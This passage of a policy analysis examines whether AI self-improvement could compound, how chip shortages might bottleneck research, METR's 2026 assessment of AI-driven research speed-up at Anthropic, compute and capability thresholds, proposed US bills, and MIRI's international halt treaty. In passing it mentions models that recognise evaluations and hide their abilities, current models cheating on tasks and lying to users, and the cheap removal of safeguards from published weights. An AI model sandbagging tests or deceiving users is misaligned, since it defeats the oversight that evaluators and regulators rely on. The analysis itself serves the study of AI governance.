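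Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, and concludes that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating further after the initial jump. It also gives a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers.

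The 60% chance of further acceleration follows almost directly from Forethought's range for r. Forethought spreads probability evenly over the range on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the probability above 1. If the range started at 0.2 instead of 0.4, only 44% would be above 1. The data can't rule out either starting point, because estimates of r from several fields of AI are very uncertain and fall on both sides of 1, as Epoch AI explains in a newsletter article on software progress.

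The article also identifies two errors in estimates of r, one that makes them too low and one that makes them too high. Some estimates assume that software improves threefold a year, while the article's own best estimate is about tenfold, with a likely range of 2-fold to 50-fold. More progress from the same research effort means a higher r. But some of that progress may have come from bigger training runs. In one experiment, a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design when researchers trained both with 10¹⁵ FLOP. With 30 times as much training compute, it was 26 times as efficient. If the best ideas help only at larger scales, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would find fewer of them.

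The experiment is weak evidence about current models. It used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and its results were extrapolated to training runs 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI adds that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than bigger runs.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, often by training a model. A company that automates research gets far more labour but no more chips, so a shortage of chips for experiments may limit its progress. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if extra labour can largely replace missing chips, for example through better-designed experiments, and complements if it can't. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

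The value of σ matters greatly when labour grows a lot. Suppose labour and chips are equally important at the start, and labour then grows 900-fold while the number of chips stays the same. With σ at 2, total research effort grows 240-fold. With σ at 1 it grows 30-fold, and with σ at 0.5 it can't more than double, however many AI researchers the company adds. These values of σ are illustrative.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives two conditions for explosive progress with a fixed stock of chips. Labour must be able to substitute for computing power, and AI must add to research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. If labour can't substitute, progress explodes only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion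 without AI.

One estimate of σ, based on the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, is 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher, as they would if they could easily replace researchers with computing.

Whitfill and Wu then measured computing power by how many experiments it could run on models nearly as large as the best ones. The best models grew so quickly that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each calculation got cheaper. The companies kept paying for experiments anyway, as they would if researchers were of little use without them. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean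 that labour can't replace experiments at all.

The same 27 observations therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers need raw computation or near-full-size experiments. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, and assumed that every company devoted the same share to research every year. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

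One reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers can learn from small experiments. If a run a thousandth of the size predicts the result at full size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. But people already do this, and Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed advantage from small experiments doesn't change their conditions, so AI would have to keep getting better at learning from them. A second reply comes from interviews for the *AI 2027* forecast, in which AI researchers expected to progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of the computing power. That suggests a mild bottleneck, although nobody has tested their guess.

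Even a mild bottleneck could change the outcome. Suppose, using an invented figure, that software doubles 2.4 times each time labour and chips both double. If labour accounts for half of research effort and σ is 1, the r that matters for the loop is 1.2. If labour accounts for only a third, that r is 0.8. This difference alone would move the world from the left-hand column of the table to the right-hand one.

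### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since looked for acceleration inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. A small team spent eleven weeks there for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

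METR concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

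The interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations for that drop. Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, or the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case some of the apparent acceleration did not happen.

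METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

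Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the 80% figure on the grounds that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, so quadrupling labour alone makes progress 2.1 times as fast, while quadrupling both makes it four times as fast. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for the extra research chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The effect of those chips is also an argument for rules that limit research compute.

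This is partly a dispute about words, because AI may be the reason the extra chips were worth buying. But it matters for whether progress compounds, because if faster progress depends on a growing supply of research chips, a shortage would slow it down.

### Is the acceleration compounding?

A company that doubles its pace of progress has sped up, but its self-improvement compounds only if the pace keeps rising. METR's figure is an average over about a year, so it can't show whether the pace was still rising at the end of that period.

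*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the figure implies a much bigger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both training compute and software, so to double overall progress through better software, researchers must find improvements about two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Ideas have also become harder to find during the months of rapid progress, which raises Cotra's estimate to roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain.

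Both sides can cite this estimate. Ten times as much labour has only doubled the pace of progress, so most of the extra effort goes into overcoming scarce experiments and harder problems. But Anthropic's human workforce can't grow tenfold in a few months, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the doubled pace. Cotra thinks it's reasonable to expect progress to speed up further as the models improve, and calculates that if the speed-up compounded at the apparent rate, it would lead to superintelligence within a year.

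Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examines the loop one step at a time. More capable models added far more research labour than Davidson had expected. That labour roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of chips, which Davidson thinks rules out the strongest bottleneck theories. In the example above with σ at 0.5, research effort could never have more than doubled. But Davidson always found it more plausible that a shortage of chips would slow progress later, and METR's result doesn't rule that out. If Tadepalli is right that research chips increased too, even the strong theories are harder to dismiss. Davidson now thinks an intelligence explosion is moderately more likely but "far from inevitable".

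AI could also take over research soon without any compounding. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's figures that AI is speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive model, the forecasters, who work at the AI Futures Project, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027. One of their simplest calculations gives a date before the end of 2027 even though it assumes that progress stays at its present pace. A government could therefore face fully automated research before anyone knows whether r is above 1.

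### How far test results carry over to research

METR also measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. After an update in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

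The faster trend is consistent with AI speeding up research, but it doesn't measure r. Time horizons could also grow faster because developers spend more on training or find a better method, and METR has changed its set of tasks. No one knows how much a doubling of the time horizon adds to research effort.

Models improve most easily on tasks with checkable answers, because developers can automatically reward a correct proof or a working program, but not a good choice of research question. Newsroom America describes an exercise in which METR asked models to design new tests for AI. METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

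*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI does their staff's work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times as long as those measured at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those measured at Google. This is a good reason not to read time horizons as forecasts of how much research AI can do unaided. It is a weaker objection to METR's work at Anthropic, since AI can speed up a team considerably while people still choose the questions.

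### What would reveal compounding

The most direct test would be to keep a company's research chips constant and time several equal improvements in software. If each took less time than the last, r would be above 1. No company is likely to stop buying chips for an experiment, but companies could report their internal models' scores and how much computing power they use for research. Outside analysts could then estimate how much of any acceleration came from added chips. This test and the signs below are inferences from the evidence above.

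Compounding would also be more likely if AI began to choose research directions that experienced staff judged worth following, or to predict the results of large training runs from ever smaller ones. If spending on experiments rose but the pace of improvement did not, that would suggest a bottleneck. The figures have to cover unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could have seen a single jump instead of a lasting acceleration.

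Several more obvious measures are unreliable:

- Staff surveys depend heavily on how companies ask the questions. Reviewing Anthropic's February risk report in May, METR (2026) found that its survey of staff provided little evidence, partly because of the small sample and the framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".
- Controlled trials have become hard to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that many programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Losing them probably made AI look less helpful than it is.
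- The amount of code a company writes can mislead in either direction. Thomas Kwa of METR observes that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total output only so far. If that other work used to take half of a researcher's time, even instant coding could only double the output. A larger rise could mean that AI is helping with the other work too, or that much of the code is wasted.

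### Amplification and distillation

Cheap inference could help AI improve itself through a method that Google DeepMind used for the board game Go. AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, began with a neural network that played at random. Before each move, the program used the network to explore about 1,600 possible continuations. The move it chose after this search was usually better than the move the network alone would have produced. Using extra computation to get a better answer from the same network is called amplification.

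DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and who would win. After this step, called distillation, the network could immediately suggest moves that had previously taken a long search to find. The next search used the improved network and found even better moves. After three days of playing against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Its improvement later slowed, as improvement does in Forethought's model when software approaches a limit.

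Ord has suggested that developers could run a similar loop with language models, by training each new model on the best answers its predecessor reached with extra inference compute and then setting it harder problems. By Ord's rule of thumb, using 100 times the usual inference compute helps about as much as using 25 times the training compute. If distilling the answers into the new model kept half of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude, each round would help about as much as 5 times the training compute, and three rounds about as much as 125 times. The figure for three rounds holds only if later rounds help as much as the first, so it doesn't show whether r is above 1.

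Distillation by itself can save a lot of computation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Model-generated data may already account for a sizeable part of recent software progress. However, language models' output can't be checked reliably in every subject. The rules of Go determine who wins, and computers can check many proofs and programs. Research judgement is harder to check, and a developer who distils bad judgement gets a model that makes the same mistakes faster. The loop should therefore work best in mathematics and programming, and less well for deciding what to study.

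### Why the three facts are not independent

Inference costs affect self-improvement because they determine how many AI researchers a company can run and how many rounds of amplification it can afford. Self-improvement also affects inference costs, since better software makes models cheaper to run. Cheap inference and compounding self-improvement are therefore more likely to occur together than separately.

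Suppose that cheap inference and compounding self-improvement each have a 50% chance. If they were independent, they would occur together 25% of the time. Now suppose that self-improvement has a 70% chance of compounding if inference is cheap and a 30% chance if it is costly. The chance of both then rises to 35%, while the chance of compounding with costly inference falls from 25% to 15%. The numbers are invented, but any positive link shifts the chances in this direction.

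Self-improvement could compound even while inference is expensive, because a large company could run the whole research loop on its own chips while everyone else was priced out. If it did compound, the cost of existing capabilities would fall quickly, but the company might use the savings to run its newest models for even longer. This combination of expensive inference and compounding progress may not last.

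Cheap inference probably also makes safeguards easier to remove. An attacker trying to restore filtered-out knowledge could use a capable model without safeguards to write some of the training text, and would pay less if that model were cheaper to run. Compounding self-improvement could strengthen or weaken safeguards, since automated researchers could look for better protections as well as cheaper attacks.

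These links make two of the eight cases more plausible than they would be if the facts were independent. In one, inference is cheap, safeguards can be removed and self-improvement compounds, so publishing a model's weights is most dangerous. In the other, inference is costly, safeguards last and self-improvement is bottlenecked, and publication changes little. The links make two other cases less plausible. In one, inference is cheap, safeguards last and self-improvement is bottlenecked, so publication is safest. In the other, inference is costly, safeguards can be removed and self-improvement compounds. In the remaining four cases, some links raise the plausibility and others lower it. This ranking is an inference from the mechanisms above, and nobody has measured how strong the links are.

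## Do rules triggered by thresholds work in every case?

A government that doesn't know which of the eight cases it is in can pass a rule that takes effect only if a particular sign appears. For example, it might require outside tests for any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation. A company might promise stronger security once its models can help a novice make a biological weapon. A rule's trigger is the measured level at which it takes effect.

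Supporters call these promises if-then commitments. Someone who expects superintelligence within a year and someone who expects progress to stall will not agree on a halt today, but they can agree on what a company should do if AI doubles the pace of its research. The sceptic gives up little by agreeing, because they don't expect that to happen. The worried side gets a promise before anyone stands to lose much by keeping it. Society also bears the burden of precautions only if they turn out to be needed.

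Rules triggered by thresholds work only if someone can measure the warning sign and the sign appears early enough to complete the response before the danger arrives.

### Training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable lets the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026. A 2023 US executive order also set a compute threshold, but President Trump revoked the order.

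A law journal article, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, explains the appeal of basing rules on training compute. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a regulator can check it afterwards. The threshold spares universities and small firms because they can't afford such large training runs. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. During GPT-3's development, OpenAI's models scored almost nothing on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when scores jumped. The article therefore recommends using the threshold to select models for closer scrutiny, and updating it regularly.

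A fixed compute threshold soon goes out of date. The article cites research finding that better algorithms improved language models as much as doubling training compute every nine months would have. After three years at that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. At the tenfold annual improvement that Epoch AI considers most likely, 10²² FLOP would be enough, although some of those gains may appear only in larger training runs. The faster AI improves its own software, the sooner the threshold stops covering dangerous models.

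Developers can also make up for a smaller training run with more inference, a problem that *The Inference Gap* calls "threshold decoupling". Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold. At the exchange rate estimated earlier, the model could use about 25 times the usual inference to match one trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is nine times the threshold. Almost anyone could do this if inference is cheap, but if it is costly, only large organisations could, and regulators can find those in other ways.

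The European rule partly closes this gap, because it counts computation used to improve a model before release, including computation used to generate synthetic training data. A developer who runs one model at length and trains another on its answers would apparently have to count both steps. The rule doesn't count the extra inference that customers pay for after release.

Compute thresholds also fail to catch people who alter a published model. In the filtering experiments, restoring the missing knowledge took less than 0.5% of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that would be less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated an altered copy as a new model only if altering it took more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at least 60 times as much. If safeguards can be removed, the rule therefore has to apply to the original model before anyone publishes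 it.

The European duties also depend on a company putting its model on the market. The Act's definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release, so a company could use such a model to speed up its own work for months. Those months may matter most if self-improvement compounds.

### Tests of what a model can do

Many company safety policies rely on capability tests instead. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is reached when an AI can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic promises to keep filters, access controls and several security measures in place for models above this threshold. Such tests measure the dangerous capability directly, so a model isn't exempt just because it was cheap to train.

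However, the result depends on how much inference the testers allow, and *The Inference Gap* warns that tests at a fixed level go out of date. Suppose testers spend $10 on each attempt and the model fails, but would have succeeded with $1,000. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the $1,000 attempt would cost an attacker $10 in less than two years. Testers of open-weight models should therefore assume that attackers will eventually be able to afford far more inference than they can today. If safeguards can be removed, testers also need to run worst-case tests on altered copies.

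Tests can also become too easy. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set would take a skilled person 16 hours or more, so METR could not give a precise time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview. Evaluators therefore have to keep adding harder tasks as models improve.

Anthropic had already run into this problem in February 2026, when it was deciding whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by evidence gathered after the release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that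 the model had automated a key field. Evidence that arrives after release can still be useful when a model stays on a company's own servers, but it would come too late for published weights, because publishing them can't be undone.

### Triggers based on the company

A law can also attach duties to a developer instead of a particular model. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, combines the two approaches by placing its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million.

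A trigger based only on a company's size would cover a large developer whether it spent its money on training, inference or better data. It could also cover models that the company never releases. This works well where inference is expensive, because only a few organisations can then run the most capable AI. It works poorly where inference is cheap and safeguards can be removed, because the danger may then come from a small group with a downloaded model.

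A threshold based on revenue would miss a new laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors but no product, so spending on research or total computing power would be a better guide. A regulator can use either measure to decide which companies to watch, but not to tell when one of their models becomes dangerous.

### Triggers for AI-driven research

Anthropic's policy has a separate threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company meets it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if there is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without much help from AI. That pace must also be double the fastest the company has sustained over at least three generations of models without such help.

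Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If training compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The second of these conditions is close to a test for compounding, because a twofold speedup that then levelled off would not meet it. Anthropic therefore has to forecast whether progress will compound, which remains unsettled. It also has to compare its progress with what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. Tadepalli's argument that extra research chips explain much of the acceleration is also relevant, though automation's share might be below half and still count as "substantial".

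Other companies define their thresholds differently. Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of its thresholds for automated AI research as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 30% chance that a crossing will be reported by late 2027. None of these triggers helps much against misuse, which can be serious even if bottlenecks limit self-improvement.

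### What happened at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the company had not reached its threshold for AI-driven research. The company had changed that threshold since its previous risk report. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company estimated the speed-up in its research at less than a factor of two.

The private version of the report was less certain. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 on one indicator from the private report's numbers, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

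METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The evidence doesn't show that Anthropic hid a clear crossing. METR's later estimates from benchmark data varied far too widely to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

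Zinner compares three versions of Anthropic's investor prospectus to show how quickly the company's position changed that autumn. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November, and the next day Cotra argued that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 9 November the company said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold by itself. The next day it declared the threshold met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

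Acting on expectations was sensible, because benchmark scores show how fast research was going months earlier. METR's review came out almost four months after 15 July, the date the August report covered. At the recent pace, the time horizons of leading models would have roughly doubled in that time. But outsiders cannot check a decision that rests on unpublished forecasts, and the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included its forecasts for future models.

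Anthropic controlled nearly every step of the process. It wrote the threshold, collected the data and decided what METR could publish. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models. Under the policy, Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision about risk and any resulting plans. The board and a separate trust must also approve the risk report if a major reason for going ahead is that competitors' models are dangerous anyway.

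Anthropic also chose the consequences. Once the company meets the threshold, its policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development, closer study of its models' behaviour and outside review of its risk reports, but not a pause. Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary, but only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model. In the November prospectus, it said it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

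Anthropic can also rewrite its policy. It has published nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. Earlier versions promised safeguards regardless of what competitors did, but the February revision dropped that promise. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. Anthropic's argument may be right, but it undermines the main attraction of an if-then commitment, which is that the parties settle the response before they come under pressure.

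### Three American bills

Legislation could take these decisions away from the companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The assessments below of these proposals as triggers are inferences.

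The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Its trigger is in effect the government's judgement that a particular model is dangerous. This lets officials adapt when old tests stop working, but the two sides would not have agreed in advance on what counts as dangerous.

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. If the evidence is missing, the model would stay unreleased, which is valuable if its safeguards can be removed. But a rule about release doesn't by itself stop a company from using a model internally to build its successor.

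The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see signs of acceleration before the public did. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These provisions make it the best suited of the three to dealing with compounding self-improvement. The Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but liability applies only after someone has been harmed.

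However, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, they would grow 32-fold in that time. Kinniment and colleagues found a time horizon of 27 hours for the best public models on tasks with checkable answers. Growth at that rate would raise it to about 860 hours, or five months of full-time work. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast. If time horizons doubled only every seven months, they would grow about 6-fold. Even then, if open-weight models stayed as far behind closed models in cyber capabilities as they are now, they would match today's best closed models well before those measures started.

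Proposals also differ in who has to prove what. Anthropic also circulated a draft bill, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Missing evidence would then count against the regulator, whereas under the MONITOR Act it would count against the developer.

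### How to make triggers more reliable

Policymakers can set a trigger well below the level they consider dangerous. The margin they need depends on R, the time from crossing the trigger to having a working response, and T, the time capabilities take to double:

safety margin = 2^(R/T)

The last column of the table covers the case where each doubling takes 11% less time than the one before, as in the earlier compounding example.

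| Time until the response works | Margin if capabilities double every 7 months | Margin if they double every 3.6 months | Margin if doublings start at 3.6 months and get shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 9 months | 2.4-fold | 5.7-fold | 6.8-fold |
| 18 months | 5.9-fold | 32-fold | 114-fold |

Suppose, for illustration, that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 1,000 hours and that capabilities double every 3.6 months. If the response takes nine months, the trigger should be set at about 180 hours. If it takes 18 months, the trigger should be set at about 31 hours, close to what the best public models can already do. Preparing the response in advance therefore helps more than measuring the threshold precisely. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences.

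Several triggers are safer than one if they have different weaknesses. Two tests might each catch 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent and either test can trigger the rule, together they catch 91% of dangerous models but wrongly flag 19% of safe ones. But the second test adds nothing if a model can recognise both and hide its abilities. A better combination would use company size to decide who must open their records, training compute to flag large projects early, and capability tests at several levels of inference to decide what happens next.

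Outside evaluators need access that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. A government evaluator with a legal right to data and unreleased models would be in a stronger position, provided the government could keep the material secure.

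Finally, a rule needs a default for when evidence is missing. If a model gets top marks on every available test, officials could treat it as having crossed the threshold until someone builds a harder test. This would give developers a reason to pay for better tests, but the rule would sometimes delay harmless models. The default can be stricter for irreversible steps. Without good evidence, a developer might have to keep the weights private but could still offer the model on its own servers under close monitoring. Internal research also needs a stricter default if self-improvement may be compounding, because switching off a model doesn't undo what the company has already learned from it.

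### Verdicts for the eight cases

The verdicts in the table are inferences. "Current designs" are the laws, bills and company policies described above, and "improved designs" combine several triggers with wide margins, outside measurement and strict defaults.

| Inference | Safeguards | Self-improvement | Current designs | Improved designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | Lasting | Bottlenecked | Hold up, with some needless delay | Hold up, with more delay |
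| Cheap | Lasting | Compounding | Could fail badly, because the response is too slow | Doubtful, because many groups can do the research |
| Cheap | Removable | Bottlenecked | Could fail badly if one dangerous model is published | Hold up only if foreign developers are covered |
| Cheap | Removable | Compounding | Fail badly | Probably still fail badly |
| Costly | Lasting | Bottlenecked | Hold up | Hold up |
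| Costly | Lasting | Compounding | Could fail badly inside a single company | Hold up if the response takes weeks, not months |
| Costly | Removable | Bottlenecked | Hold up until running costs fall | Hold up if tests allow for lower costs later |
| Costly | Removable | Compounding | Could fail badly | Hold up only if the response takes weeks and the weights stay secure |

Better design helps most when inference is expensive, because regulators then have only a few organisations to watch. In the fourth row, a trigger could prevent disaster only if it was based on a forecast, took effect before the dangerous model existed, and applied to every developer in the world able to train such a model.

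## Does halting or slowing frontier development work in every case?

Some rules take effect only when a set condition is met, and these fail if a dangerous model arrives before the response. A halt on frontier development, meaning the training of ever more capable models, avoids this by stopping developers first. A halt is most useful if AI systems can improve themselves and each improvement speeds up the next, but only if governments can enforce it on everyone able to keep training such models.

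### The argument for stopping first

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a detailed case for a halt. They want to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, until developers know how to make it safe, and they argue that nobody yet knows how to align such a system. Companies still can't stop current models from cheating on tasks and lying to users, even though that should be easier than controlling a system smarter than its makers.

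Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a company that plans to stop just short of danger may overshoot. If AI is doing the research by then, far more capable systems could follow within months. People can resume development if they stop too early, but they may never recover from losing control of AI. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction, which is about what many experts estimate, would justify a halt. They point out that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against much less likely accidents.

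The 10% figure is expert opinion, since nobody can measure the danger directly, but the argument would still be persuasive at 5%. It is weaker on whether a halt would work, and even a large risk justifies a halt only if the halt would make the risk much smaller.

Some companies hope that AI will work out how to control more capable AI, and a long halt would delay that. Scher and colleagues reply that people would first have to trust or control the AI doing this work, and that one capable enough to solve the problem quickly might be too dangerous to build.

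### What MIRI's agreement would ban

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium. MIRI's version, led by the United States and China, sets these limits:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| New training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training above 10²² FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
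| Training below 10²² FLOP | Allowed without oversight |

The halt might last for decades, and its limits on training compute are low. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using those models, and an international technical body could exempt safe projects such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues chose the limits based on the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithms have since improved at the rate they cite, threefold a year, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would achieve as much as a run of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2025. At tenfold a year, it would match a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Negotiators would probably have to start with a lower cap.

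To stop this erosion, the agreement would also ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods of training a model across many small sites.

MIRI's caps appear to leave a gap, because they count only computation that changes a model's weights. A developer could run an existing model at length to write training data, and only the training that followed would count. Ruiloba Portilla considers this a more serious challenge to the caps than extra inference after release, because such data is rapidly getting cheaper to produce. Inspectors would review the data for training runs above 10²² FLOP, but not for smaller ones.

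### How inspectors would check

Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a declared site. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones.

Inspectors would monitor the declared sites with cameras and power measurements, and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so slow connections between chips could let a site run existing models but not train new ones. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't check. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to give written approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP.

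Intelligence agencies would search for hidden clusters. In the table below, the times to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and the judgements about detection come from Scher and colleagues. The times to reach 10²⁶ FLOP are calculated from the same speeds.

| Hidden H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Probably hard |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
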